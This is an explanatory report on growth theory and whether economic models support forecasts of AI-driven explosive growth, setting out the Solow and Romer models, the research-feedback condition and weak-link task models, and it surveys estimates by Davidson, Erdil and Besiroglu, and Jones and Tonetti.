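# Do Growth Models Support Predictions of an AI-Driven Growth Explosion?

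## How growth models work and what counts as explosive growth

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why the output of a country, or of the world, rises over decades and centuries. Its main tool is the growth model, a short system of equations in which machines, workers and know-how produce goods, and some of those goods go into making more machines and know-how. Economists built most of these models to explain the steady growth of rich countries in the industrial era. More recently, some researchers have used them to study what would happen if machines could do all the work that people do. In many of the models, growth then keeps accelerating, and in some, output reaches infinity within a finite time.

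Many growth models predict explosive growth once machines replace workers. Nobody takes the infinity in these models literally, but it is harder to decide whether we should expect explosive growth in the world economy.

### What counts as explosive

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the total annual output of the world economy. That is about ten times the recent rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) keeps the 30% figure but requires GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that recovery from a collapse does not count.

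At 2% annual growth, output doubles in 35 years. At 10% it doubles in a little over seven years, and at 30% in about two years and eight months. Over 25 years, output grows by a factor of 1.6 at 2%, 11 at 10% and about 700 at 30%. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at roughly 2% a year since 1900, and world output has never grown at anything close to 30%. China's economy averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, but it did so by catching up with richer countries.

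The threshold for explosive growth concerns how fast the economy grows, not whether its growth rate is rising. An economy that grew at exactly 35% every year would be explosive, but its growth would only be exponential because the rate is constant. Growth is super-exponential when the rate itself rises, for example from 2% to 2.1% to 2.2%, and an economy growing this way could still spend centuries below the threshold. People often conflate the two concepts when they argue about AI and growth.

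### Machines, workers and diminishing returns

A model starts with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is technology, which covers whatever lets the same machines and workers produce more. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. It is usually about one third, close to the share of income that goes to the owners of capital.

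If K and L both double, output doubles, which economists call constant returns to scale. If only K doubles, output rises by 26% when α is one third, so doubling output with the same workers takes eight times as many machines. Davidson gives the example of adding more and more good laptops, which make people more productive at first, until nobody is left to use the next one. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns to capital, and much of growth theory depends on it.

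Capital grows because people save part of what they produce and invest it. If they save a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, then

dK/dt = sY − δK

The economist Robert Solow worked out where this process leads in his 1956 paper *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*. (He measured output net of wear, so δ does not appear in his version.) In an economy with a saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5%, and A and L both fixed at 1, investment exceeds wear while capital is scarce, so the stock grows. But each new machine adds less output than the one before, while wear rises in proportion to the stock, so wear eventually catches up with investment. Growth stops at K = 8 and Y = 2, where investment and wear both equal 0.4. Doubling the saving rate to 40% eventually raises output to about 2.8, after which growth stops again.

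When the labour force grows, total output grows too, but output per worker still settles at a fixed level. Saving more makes a country richer but does not permanently raise its growth rate. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) said that the permanent growth rate of output per unit of labour "depends entirely on the rate of technological progress in the broadest sense".

How much growth a given rate of technical progress brings is easy to work out. In the Cobb-Douglas formula the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of A, plus α times that of capital, plus (1−α) times that of labour. In the long run capital and output grow at the same rate. Solving for that rate gives

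growth of output = growth of labour + (growth of A)/(1−α)

With α at one third, technical progress of 1% a year yields 1.5% annual growth in output per worker, because some of the extra output from better technology is invested in more machines. The growth rate equals the rate of technical progress divided by 1 − α, so as α approaches one, even slow technical progress produces very fast growth.

Solow's model does not explain what determines A. Economists who use it choose the rate of technical progress themselves, which is why they call such models exogenous. Davidson looked at a number of papers that project GWP to 2100 and found that most of them do this, typically with technology advancing at a constant rate. Because the steady growth in those projections is assumed, it is not evidence that steady growth will last.

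### Why ideas behave differently from machines

Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, brought technology inside the model. His starting point was a difference between two kinds of goods. A machine is rival: while one factory uses it, no other factory can. A design is non-rival, because any number of factories can follow the same blueprint at once. A worker's skill is rival too, since it sits in one body, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. (Software that did a worker's job would be a design in Romer's sense, though every running copy would need hardware, and hardware is rival.)

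Because ideas are non-rival, an economy that doubles all its inputs can more than double its output. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds one factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double production, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it also doubled the engineering time, and the 20,000 hours produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, it would have doubled every input and tripled the amount of storage it produces.

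Suppose output is F(A, X), where A is technology and X is all the rival inputs. Copying every factory and its staff doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If better technology raises output, then doubling A as well must more than double it, so F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). Economists call this increasing returns to scale. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling K and L doubles output, and doubling A along with them quadruples it.

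Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, uses computers to explain the consequence. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while one more idea, such as the code for the first spreadsheet, can make any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. More people can produce more ideas, which everyone can use. Solow's model lacks this effect because each worker needs a separate machine.

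The argument shows increasing returns to all inputs combined, including ideas. Whether growth accelerates also depends on how new ideas are produced.

### The research equation

Models that explain technical progress from within, called endogenous growth models, add an equation for research. In the form that Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use in their survey of the field, and leaving out a constant of proportion, it reads

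dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

R is research effort, from scientists or machines. The exponent λ is below one if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many of them produce less than twice the progress. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, A^(−β) R^λ. When β is above zero, each advance raises the research effort needed for the next gain of the same percentage.

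Romer's model set β at zero, so a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever. Jones objects that research effort has risen exponentially for decades while growth has not sped up, which suggests that β is above zero. Models with β above zero are called semi-endogenous.

The ratio of the two exponents, the research returns r = λ/β, is usually what matters most. If research effort is 1% higher at every date, technology ends up about r% higher. If effort grows at a constant rate, technology growth settles at r times that rate. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for r in the economy as a whole. With that value, research effort that grows by 3% a year brings technical progress of 1% a year, and doubling the level of technology takes eight times the research effort.

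| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | output |
| K | capital |
| L | labour |
| A | technology |
| α | exponent on capital in the production function |
| s, δ | saving rate, depreciation rate |
| R | research effort |
| λ | how well research effort scales when more of it runs at once |
| β | how fast ideas get harder to find |
| r = λ/β | research returns |

Some papers use different notation from this report. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, write β for the exponent on capital and φ for what this report calls β in the research equation.

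### Three shapes of growth

Output feeds back into its own growth by paying for more machines and more research. A single equation shows what different strengths of feedback do:

dY/dt = Y^(1+b)

A constant in front of the right-hand side would only change the units. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of Y^b, so each time output doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^b. If b is negative, growth slows as the economy gets bigger. If b is zero, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If b is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger.

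Writing g for the growth rate at the start and Y₀ for output at the start, the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ (1 − b g t)^(−1/b)

and at b = 0 this turns into the familiar exponential. For positive b the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/(b g), and output becomes infinite there. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. It looks like a trick of algebra until one adds up the doubling times. With b at one half and growth starting at 3%, the first doubling takes 19.5 years. Each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before: 13.8 years, then 9.8, then 6.9. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span, because a series that shrinks in this way has a finite sum, which here is 66.7 years.

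The table sets that economy beside two others. All three start with output of 1 and growth of 3%.

| b | Output after 30 years | Output after 60 years | Growth rate in year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 100 | 30% |

After 30 years the three economies differ about as much as ordinary countries do, and after 60 they differ far more. The accelerating economy reaches 30% growth almost seven years before the singularity, when its output is 100 times its starting level. A forecast of explosive growth therefore requires the equation to hold for a long time, but not all the way to infinity.

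That distance depends heavily on b. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, output has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/b). That factor is ten if b is 1 but ten billion if b is 0.1, which is so large that the word "explosion" no longer means much. A forecaster therefore has to show more than that b is above zero.

Researchers have tried to estimate b from historical data. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the equation to two thousand years of world population and got a singularity on 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version with random shocks to estimates of GWP since 10,000 BCE. He found a b of 0.55 and a median explosion year of 2047. Roodman says output will not become infinite, but he thinks the fit may still be a sign that output will rise much higher, or that the world economy is less stable than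 the last two centuries suggest.

Under the 1960 equation, population should have grown ever faster. But by 2020, as Roodman notes, it was growing by only about 1% a year, and the United Nations expected that rate to fall. For most of history, more output meant more food and so more people, and more people meant more ideas. The forecast failed because more output stopped leading to more people in the rich countries, where, from about 1880 by Davidson's dating, families had fewer children as incomes rose. The value of b can therefore change, because it depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that their stock rises when output rises.

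In Solow's model only capital accumulates. Without depreciation or technical progress, it follows the equation above with b = α − 1, or about −2/3. Technology with a fixed number of researchers follows the same equation with b = −β, which is also negative. Growth from either feedback loop alone therefore fades, but the two loops reinforce each other when combined. If machines could do any worker's job, output could also buy labour, which would raise b above zero under certain conditions on α and r. Ordinary exponential growth requires b to be exactly zero, and Davidson cites a theorem that extends this kind of knife-edge condition to a wide class of models.

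Some models produce a path that the equation does not cover. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines substitute perfectly for workers and the number of machines that each machine can build in a year rises at a steady percentage rate. The growth rate in this economy eventually passes any threshold, but output stays finite at every date, so growth can be explosive without a singularity.

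### If machines can do everything, and whether they will

The claim that growth will explode if AI can do all tasks is conditional. No growth model can show by itself that growth will explode, because the modeller assumes that such AI arrives. Davidson gives a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century, and of more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does. Multiplying these gives a little over 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and an ensuing explosion by 2100 at about even. Trammell and Korinek set out the conditions under which growth would accelerate but do not estimate how likely those conditions are.

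In most of the models Davidson reviews, full automation produces explosive growth for plausible parameter values. For the actual economy, assuming the same AI, he says only that the probability of explosive growth is above one third. The models leave out regulation, scarce materials and experiments that can't be sped up. Readers can check mathematically what a model implies under given assumptions, but applying that result to the actual economy takes judgement and is much less certain.

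*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, shows how much depends on the assumption. Its model converts assumed paths of AI capability into paths of GDP, wages and unemployment up to 2030. In the "modest" scenario, one of three, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

Solow began his 1956 article by observing that every theory rests on assumptions that are not quite true. Most of them do little harm, he argued, but an assumption that a result depends on should be realistic. The prediction of explosive growth depends on machines replacing labour more or less everywhere, and there are three views on whether growth models support it. Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, hold that they do, because standard theories of quite different kinds predict explosive growth once AI can replace workers.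 Other economists reply that automation will leave some weak links, tasks that are essential to output and hard to improve, and that these will hold growth down however fast everything else advances. A third view is that models built to describe growth of a few per cent a year cannot support a forecast of 30%.

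## The case that growth models support the prediction

The case for an explosion starts from the fact that rich countries can turn output into more machines and more research but no longer turn it into more people. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any task a human worker can do, at lower cost. The labour force would then consist of people and robots. Because robots are machines, the economy could add more of them by investing, so labour would again be an input that the economy can accumulate.

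In the old loop, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. Robots would take the place of the missing people. Davidson grants that this amounts to claiming that "this time is different", since AI research would have to pay off far better than the average research of the past century. But he adds that the economy would only be returning to the way it worked for most of history.

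Erdil and Besiroglu use the same reasoning to explain why they don't expect other inventions to have a similar effect. Electricity, cars and computers did not speed up growth in rich countries, and the two economists doubt that fusion power would. Labour is the most important input and also the one that investment cannot increase. In the standard models, an invention that allows investment to increase the supply of labour removes the main limit on growth.

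### When the feedback is strong enough

Suppose that production depends on machines with an exponent of 0.35, on labour with 0.55 and on land with 0.10. Once robots far outnumber human workers, nearly all labour is something that investors have bought. If they split their spending between robots and other machines in fixed proportions, the two stocks grow together and a single K can stand for both. It takes on both exponents, so α rises from 0.35 to 0.9, and only land stays fixed:

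Y = A K^α F^(1−α)

F is the fixed factor. If we ignore depreciation, capital grows by the amount invested, so dK/dt = sY. Technology follows the research equation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ, where research effort R is now a constant share of output because output can buy researchers.

Suppose output is 1% higher at every date. Investment is then 1% higher too, and in time so is K, which adds α% to output. Research effort is also 1% higher, which in time raises A by r% and adds another r% to output. The initial 1% therefore leads to a further (α + r)%. Growth accelerates if α + r is above 1, because each round of the loop is stronger than the last, and fades if it is below 1, because each round is weaker.

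The algebra of steady growth puts the dividing line in the same place. With F fixed, the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of A plus α times that of K. If output grows at a constant rate g, then K also grows at g, and A grows at r times g. This gives

g = r g + α g

which can hold for a positive g only if α + r = 1. Ordinary exponential growth is again a knife-edge, and the condition for an explosion is α + r > 1.

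Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be 0.32, an estimate for the whole US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so α has to exceed 0.68. Land and other fixed inputs could then account for almost a third of production without stopping the acceleration. That allowance is generous for a modern economy but less so for a farming one. Davidson notes that the economist Michael Kremer took one third as a high estimate of land's share, based on sharecropping contracts. At that value α + r is 0.99, just below the required threshold of 1.

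Erdil and Besiroglu's derivation also shows how strong the acceleration is. In the long run the growth rate is proportional to Y^b, with

b = (α + r − 1)/(α + 1/β)

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes 1/β equal to r. The table compares three values of α.

| | α = 0.35 (people still do the work) | α = 0.68 (threshold) | α = 0.9 (robots do the work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α + r | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
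| b | −0.49 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Effect on the growth rate when output doubles | falls by 29% | none | rises by 13% |

At 0.35, labour is a fixed input, like land, and growth fades unless a growing population keeps supplying researchers. At 0.9, growth accelerates, but slowly. Output has to rise about 350,000-fold for the growth rate to rise tenfold, and an economy growing at 3% a year would take about 165 years to reach 30%. Meeting the condition therefore implies that growth would eventually become explosive, but a forecast of explosive growth this century also needs something that raises growth quickly at the start.

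The condition does not depend much on how one models research. Davidson considers a version where research uses machines, labour and land directly, in the same proportions as the rest of the economy. Growth then accelerates if α/(1−α) exceeds β, where α is capital's share. Bloom and colleagues' estimate puts β at about 3. Capital's recent share of about 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.67. If robots did all the work, the ratio would be 9. It reaches 3 when capital's share is 0.75, so on this model partial automation could be enough. Davidson thinks capital is unlikely to reach that share within a couple of decades but could by the end of the century.

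Whether growth accelerates depends on what AI automates. If AI takes over research but people remain essential to making goods, Davidson's condition for acceleration is that β be below 1, and the estimate of 3 is well above that. If AI also takes over the production of goods, the condition for acceleration is met by a wide margin.

### Growth without research

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument could supply the fast start. It leaves research out altogether and holds technology constant. Output depends on labour with an exponent of 0.7 and on capital with 0.3, and investment can now buy either. Doubling both doubles output, so there are no diminishing returns to slow growth down and no increasing returns to speed it up. Growth settles at a constant rate, which depends on how many workers a dollar of investment buys. Using US figures for output, employment and capital, they get

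growth rate = 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

Here s is the saving rate, and c is the cost in dollars of building an AI system that does the work of one person.

To estimate c, they start from the brain's computing power, which Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put at roughly 10^15 operations a second. Hardware of that capacity cost about $15,000 when they wrote. With c at $15,000 and a saving rate of 20%, the formula gives growth of 30%. The average American worker in their data produces about $110,000 a year, so a $15,000 machine that could do the same job would at first earn back its cost within months. Its owner could then buy another, which helps explain why growth could be so fast.

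But the predicted growth rate depends heavily on c. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second, which Carlsmith also thought possible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is only 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect c to fall over time, since the price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years, and a tenfold fall in c multiplies the growth rate by five. They also point out that software might come to use hardware more efficiently than the brain does.

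Several omissions, however, make the formula too favorable to explosive growth. It leaves out wear, and if hardware lost 30% of its value each year, the saving rate would have to be 40%. It includes the price of the computing but not of the robot body, although an industrial robot cost around $100,000. It also assumes that chips stay cheap regardless of demand, but by Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate, all the computing hardware then in the world could have run at most 100 million such workers. They also examine investment delays and conclude that these hardly matter compared with the uncertainty about costs, but in their model a delay of a little over three years cuts a growth rate of 30% to less than 19%.

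Doubling the number of people doubles output because there are twice as many people to feed and house. But if the extra workers are machines that consume nothing, all the growth has to come from higher consumption per human, which may be harder to achieve without better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this objection, but they answer that lifting everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over, using only goods and services that already exist.

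Land limits this route too. Davidson describes a model with a land share of 0.1, in which technology improves machines at a constant rate set outside the model. After full automation, output grows nine times as fast as machines improve, so 1% improvement a year gives 9% growth, which is a large increase but well short of explosive. In a similar model from 2001, the economist Robin Hanson assumed that computers double in productivity every two years, and full automation raised annual growth from 4.3% to 45%.

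### A surge on the way to automation

Replacing human labour with machine labour could raise output enough to push growth above 30% during the transition, even if growth later returned to normal. Economists call such a one-off gain in output a level effect. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate its size for an economy in which AI takes over most tasks but a fraction f still needs people.

The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ. When σ is below 1 the tasks are complements, and output is limited by whichever tasks are done least. If AI makes the automated tasks practically free and people move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of

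(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

If people still do a tenth of tasks and σ is one half, output rises by a factor of 100. It rises partly because each remaining task has ten times as many people working on it, and partly because only a tenth as many tasks limit output. That is growth of 58% a year if the rise takes ten years, or about 6% a year if it takes 80.

In a harsher case, a quarter of tasks stay with people and σ is one third. Output then rises eightfold, and growth averages 30% a year only if the transition takes less than eight years. The surge therefore depends on the speed of automation as well as the number of tasks left to people. It also requires AI to do vastly more of each automated task than people did. If AI could supply only nine times the human effort, output would rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their three arguments.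 It has the advantage of not requiring full automation, though weak links could shrink the gain.

### A simulation of the transition

Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review, has built a simulation of the years in which automation spreads. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes its three linked parts. The first converts spending on chips, chip design and algorithms into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. The second converts effective compute into digital workers. Using more of it to train AI systems increases the number of tasks they can do, while using more to run them increases the number of digital workers on each task. The third combines people, digital workers, other capital and a fixed factor such as land to calculate world output.

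Part of that output then pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest over time to give people the most valuable stream of consumption. Tasks are complements, and building up capital quickly costs extra. GATE holds technology outside AI constant, so it omits the loop through general research that drives the α + r condition. Its growth comes from the build-up of digital workers.

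Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the simulation's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only about 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do 50 to 70% of them. They had expected growth this fast to require far more automation. The surge formula helps to explain the result. At GATE's default σ of about 0.6, automating 30% of tasks can multiply the economy's effective labour by up to 2.5. A 2.5-fold increase over five years is growth of 20% a year.

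Potlogea and Ho call the default forecast, in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, extremely unlikely. To see what would lower it, they switched on three additional frictions: AI developers do too little research because they capture only part of its benefit, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who lose a task to AI cannot move to another. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

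Even with the frictions added, every run of the simulation assumes that full automation is possible, though investors may doubt it. The model's investment figures also don't match the real economy. Its optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, when the $500 billion pledged to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project was considered enormous. Adding the research friction and the investors' doubts lowers initial investment only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap and take it partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. But investment creates the digital workers, so if the model overstates investment this much, its growth rates for the early years are probably much too high as well.

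They also list omissions that make GATE too cautious, the most important being growth in general technology. They conclude that neither side should be very confident, and that a probability of explosive growth by the end of the century below 1% or above 99% is probably miscalibrated. They are more puzzled by the confident sceptics, whose view they consider dominant among economists.

### The objection that infinite output is absurd

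When α + r exceeds 1, output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. Solow mocked predictions of this sort in 1994, remarking that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and another to say that "it will exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Infinite output is impossible, which raises the question of whether to trust the model's predictions for the decades before that date.

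Davidson replies that every model holds only within limits. Newton's mechanics, for example, works well for trains even though it fails near the speed of light. The growth loop must stop once the economy is using its physical resources as well as possible, but that doesn't imply the limit is close. Some models with explosive growth never reach infinity. And even after technology hit its ceiling, a fully automated economy could keep growing at a high constant rate for as long as it could keep building machines.

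The infinity causes a practical problem in GATE. The model holds general technology constant partly because letting it respond to research would often have produced unbounded consumption, which the model's planner cannot weigh against anything else.

Physical limits leave room for a growth explosion that starts fast. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that built-up land could expand almost a hundredfold. If output rose in proportion to resource use, a hundredfold increase would still allow more than 17 years of 30% annual growth.

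Resource limits leave much less room for a growth explosion that builds up slowly. With α at 0.9 and r at 0.32, a thousandfold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by only about 3.5, which would take an economy from 3% growth to a little over 10%. Unless technology greatly reduced the resources needed for each unit of output, the feedback through research would reach those limits before growth became explosive. Davidson's reply therefore answers the objection about infinity, but a forecast of 30% growth still relies heavily on cheap AI workers or rapid automation to raise growth initially.

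### How likely the proponents think it is

In his main text, Davidson puts the probability of an explosion at more than 10%. This is a lower bound, which he gets by multiplying a lower bound on the probability that good enough AI arrives in time by a lower bound on the probability that an explosion follows. His best guess is about 30%, and he explains how he reached it in an appendix.

He first asks whether AI that can do any job a person could do remotely will exist by 2080. He estimates the probability at about 45%, a weighted average of a forecast based on the cost of computing, a survey of AI researchers and his own earlier estimate from historical analogies. He then asks whether such AI would tend to cause explosive growth. He puts 80% weight on theories in which ideas drive growth, since these predict an explosion, and raises the figure to 90% because several other theories agree. He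 then lowers it back to 80% because all the models might fail in an economy where machines replace labour. He also allows a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck prevents explosive growth, a question he says he researched very little. That leaves 60%, and 60% of 45% is 27%. A small allowance for explosive growth without AI brings the total close to 30%.

Davidson warns that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He intends only the claim that the probability exceeds 10% to be robust. The calculation also shows how much he trusts the models, since he subtracts just ten percentage points for the chance that they all fail together.

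Erdil and Besiroglu ask what could prevent an explosion. They examine nine objections and judge none likely to succeed. They give five a 10% to 33% chance of succeeding: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI systems too unreliable to deploy, and statistics that miss the growth. They give the other four a 1% to 10% chance. They doubt that regulation would hold for decades against such large economic and military incentives. As a historical example, they cite England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and the government had repealed them by the 1840s.

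Each of the nine objections is unlikely to succeed on its own, but if we take the middle of each range and treat the objections as independent, the chance that none succeeds is only about one in four. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a higher figure because they think the objections are correlated. They argue that large numbers of AI systems would find ways around many bottlenecks at once if they were very good at solving problems, while several obstacles would hold if the systems were mediocre. Much of their optimism depends on this assumption, which they support with argument rather than data.

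Their introduction gives roughly even odds that widespread automation will happen and lead to explosive growth, but in the discussion they call explosive growth about as likely as not (33% to 66%) if AI automates nearly everything. Both estimates can be right only if automation on that scale is at least 75% likely this century. (They also cite Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, although his appendix gives it as the overall probability.) They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low for the conditional claim, but advise against high confidence because the prediction applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

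## The case that hard-to-automate tasks hold growth down

Some economists who doubt that growth will explode use the same growth theory as those who expect it, but change one assumption. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, an economy that is short of workers can still raise output without limit by adding machines. These economists instead assume that production consists of many complementary tasks, so output depends mostly on the weakest ones. In an article that Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes, Charles Jones illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals had turned brittle in the cold.

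### The task model

The usual formula combines the amounts Y_i of all the tasks into output Y:

Y = [average of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

Suppose there are ten equally important tasks and σ is one half. The inner exponent is then −1, so we calculate output by inverting the amount of each task, averaging the ten results and inverting the average. At the start, workers do one unit of each task and output is 1. Then AI begins to supply unlimited amounts of nine of the tasks. The inverses of those nine amounts fall to zero, so the average falls to a tenth and output rises to 10. If all the workers from those nine tasks move to the last one, it has ten times as many workers and output rises to 100, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation. After that, output per worker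 can rise only as fast as people get better at the one task they still do.

This is a ceiling on the level of output and does not by itself limit the growth rate. A tenfold rise in output means growth of 26% a year over ten years, but only 4.7% a year over fifty. *GATE* also treats tasks as complements, but growth in its model is still explosive because AI spreads through the economy so quickly. An argument for slow growth based on weak links therefore also needs evidence about how fast machines take over tasks.

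### Why past automation has not sped up growth

Machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries, yet growth in the richest countries has been steady for most of that time. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, uses the task model to explain how both can be true. In the model, automation has two opposite effects on the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. The share rises as machines take over more tasks. But automation also lowers the price of what machines produce, and because tasks are complements, people do not buy much more of it. Spending shifts to the things that people still do, which lowers the machine owners' share. Economists call this shift Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a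 growing share of the economy.

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the economy can grow at an ordinary, steady rate even as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. Capital's share of income then settles at about one third. Workers still earn the other two thirds because the few tasks they do are both essential and expensive.

The balance depends on the pace of automation, which Aghion and his co-authors simply assume. They say it could be faster or slower, and that economists do not know enough to say which. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that get better at a task by accumulating data on it. In this model, the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect, and capital's share of income keeps growing even though tasks are complements.

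### Measuring automation since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure the pace of automation instead of assuming it. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks that were essential to an industry in 1950 and still are today, then to judge what share of each task machines did at various dates. For American private business as a whole, the answers imply that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took on 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

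Jones and Tonetti combine these figures with official data on output, capital and wages to estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automating a task brings little immediate gain, because firms switch when a machine costs the same as a worker for that task. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. They calculate that at least 87% of the productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after that year.

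Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic". In their robustness check, if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the lower bound on the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The lists also leave out work that did not exist in 1950. Jones and Tonetti justify this by treating new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, which keeps the model simple but may make the economy look more automated than it is.

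### If AI did all the desk work for nothing

Before they simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if AI suddenly made some tasks free. If those tasks account for a share c of GDP today, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−c))^(σ/(1−σ))

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, unlimited free software would raise American output by less than 1%, because software is only about 2% of GDP. Cognitive tasks account for perhaps a third of GDP, and making them all free would raise output by just under a fifth. Jones's article, as Conversable Economist reports it, gives a gain of 19% even if cognitive tasks are half of all inputs. The formula yields that figure when σ is 0.2.

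Computers offer a precedent for such small gains. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers do the inversion very quickly.

The formula gives low numbers partly because it assumes that no one moves to a different task. If displaced office workers took up manual tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%, with σ at 0.3 and the same stock of machines. The software example also counts only the tasks that software does now. People who expect an explosion think software will take over tasks that today have nothing to do with the software industry, and the 2% figure doesn't cover those.

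### Simulating the next two centuries

The simulation adds a research loop similar to the one behind the condition α + r > 1. A fixed share of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. Firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, so r is one third.

Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. One continues the trend of private business since 1950. The other assumes that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. For each speed, they try three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks permanently, or, in the baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

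| | Past trend continues | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 |
| Machines eventually do everything | explosion, but after 2100 | infinite income before 2060 |
| Human share shrinks towards zero | slow climb towards 19% a year | explosion |
| People keep 3% of tasks | growth finally falls to a low rate | growth finally falls to a low rate |

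If automation continues at its past pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth, and the three endings look the same for the next 75 years. If automation moves at the speed of the computer industry, growth must pass 30% between 2040 and 2060 unless some tasks are never automated. Davidson asked about explosive growth by 2100, so the fast version of the leading sceptical model can reach it at least 40 years before his cutoff. However, that version starts from growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual US rate.

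The feedback calculation from the robot economy shows where the weak links have their effect. There, an extra 1% of output led to a further (α + r)%. Here it leads to a further

α + r [α θ_K + (1−α) θ_L]

per cent, where θ_K and θ_L are the percentages by which machines and people improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. If both are 1, the formula turns back into α + r. In an economy where robots do all the work, α rises to about 0.9. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline it stays near 0.36 however many tasks machines take over, because the Baumol effect keeps making machine work cheaper. With θ_L at 0.5 and θ_K at 4.13, the value for private business, the sum is 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. With θ_K at 9.96, the value for computers, it is 1.66.

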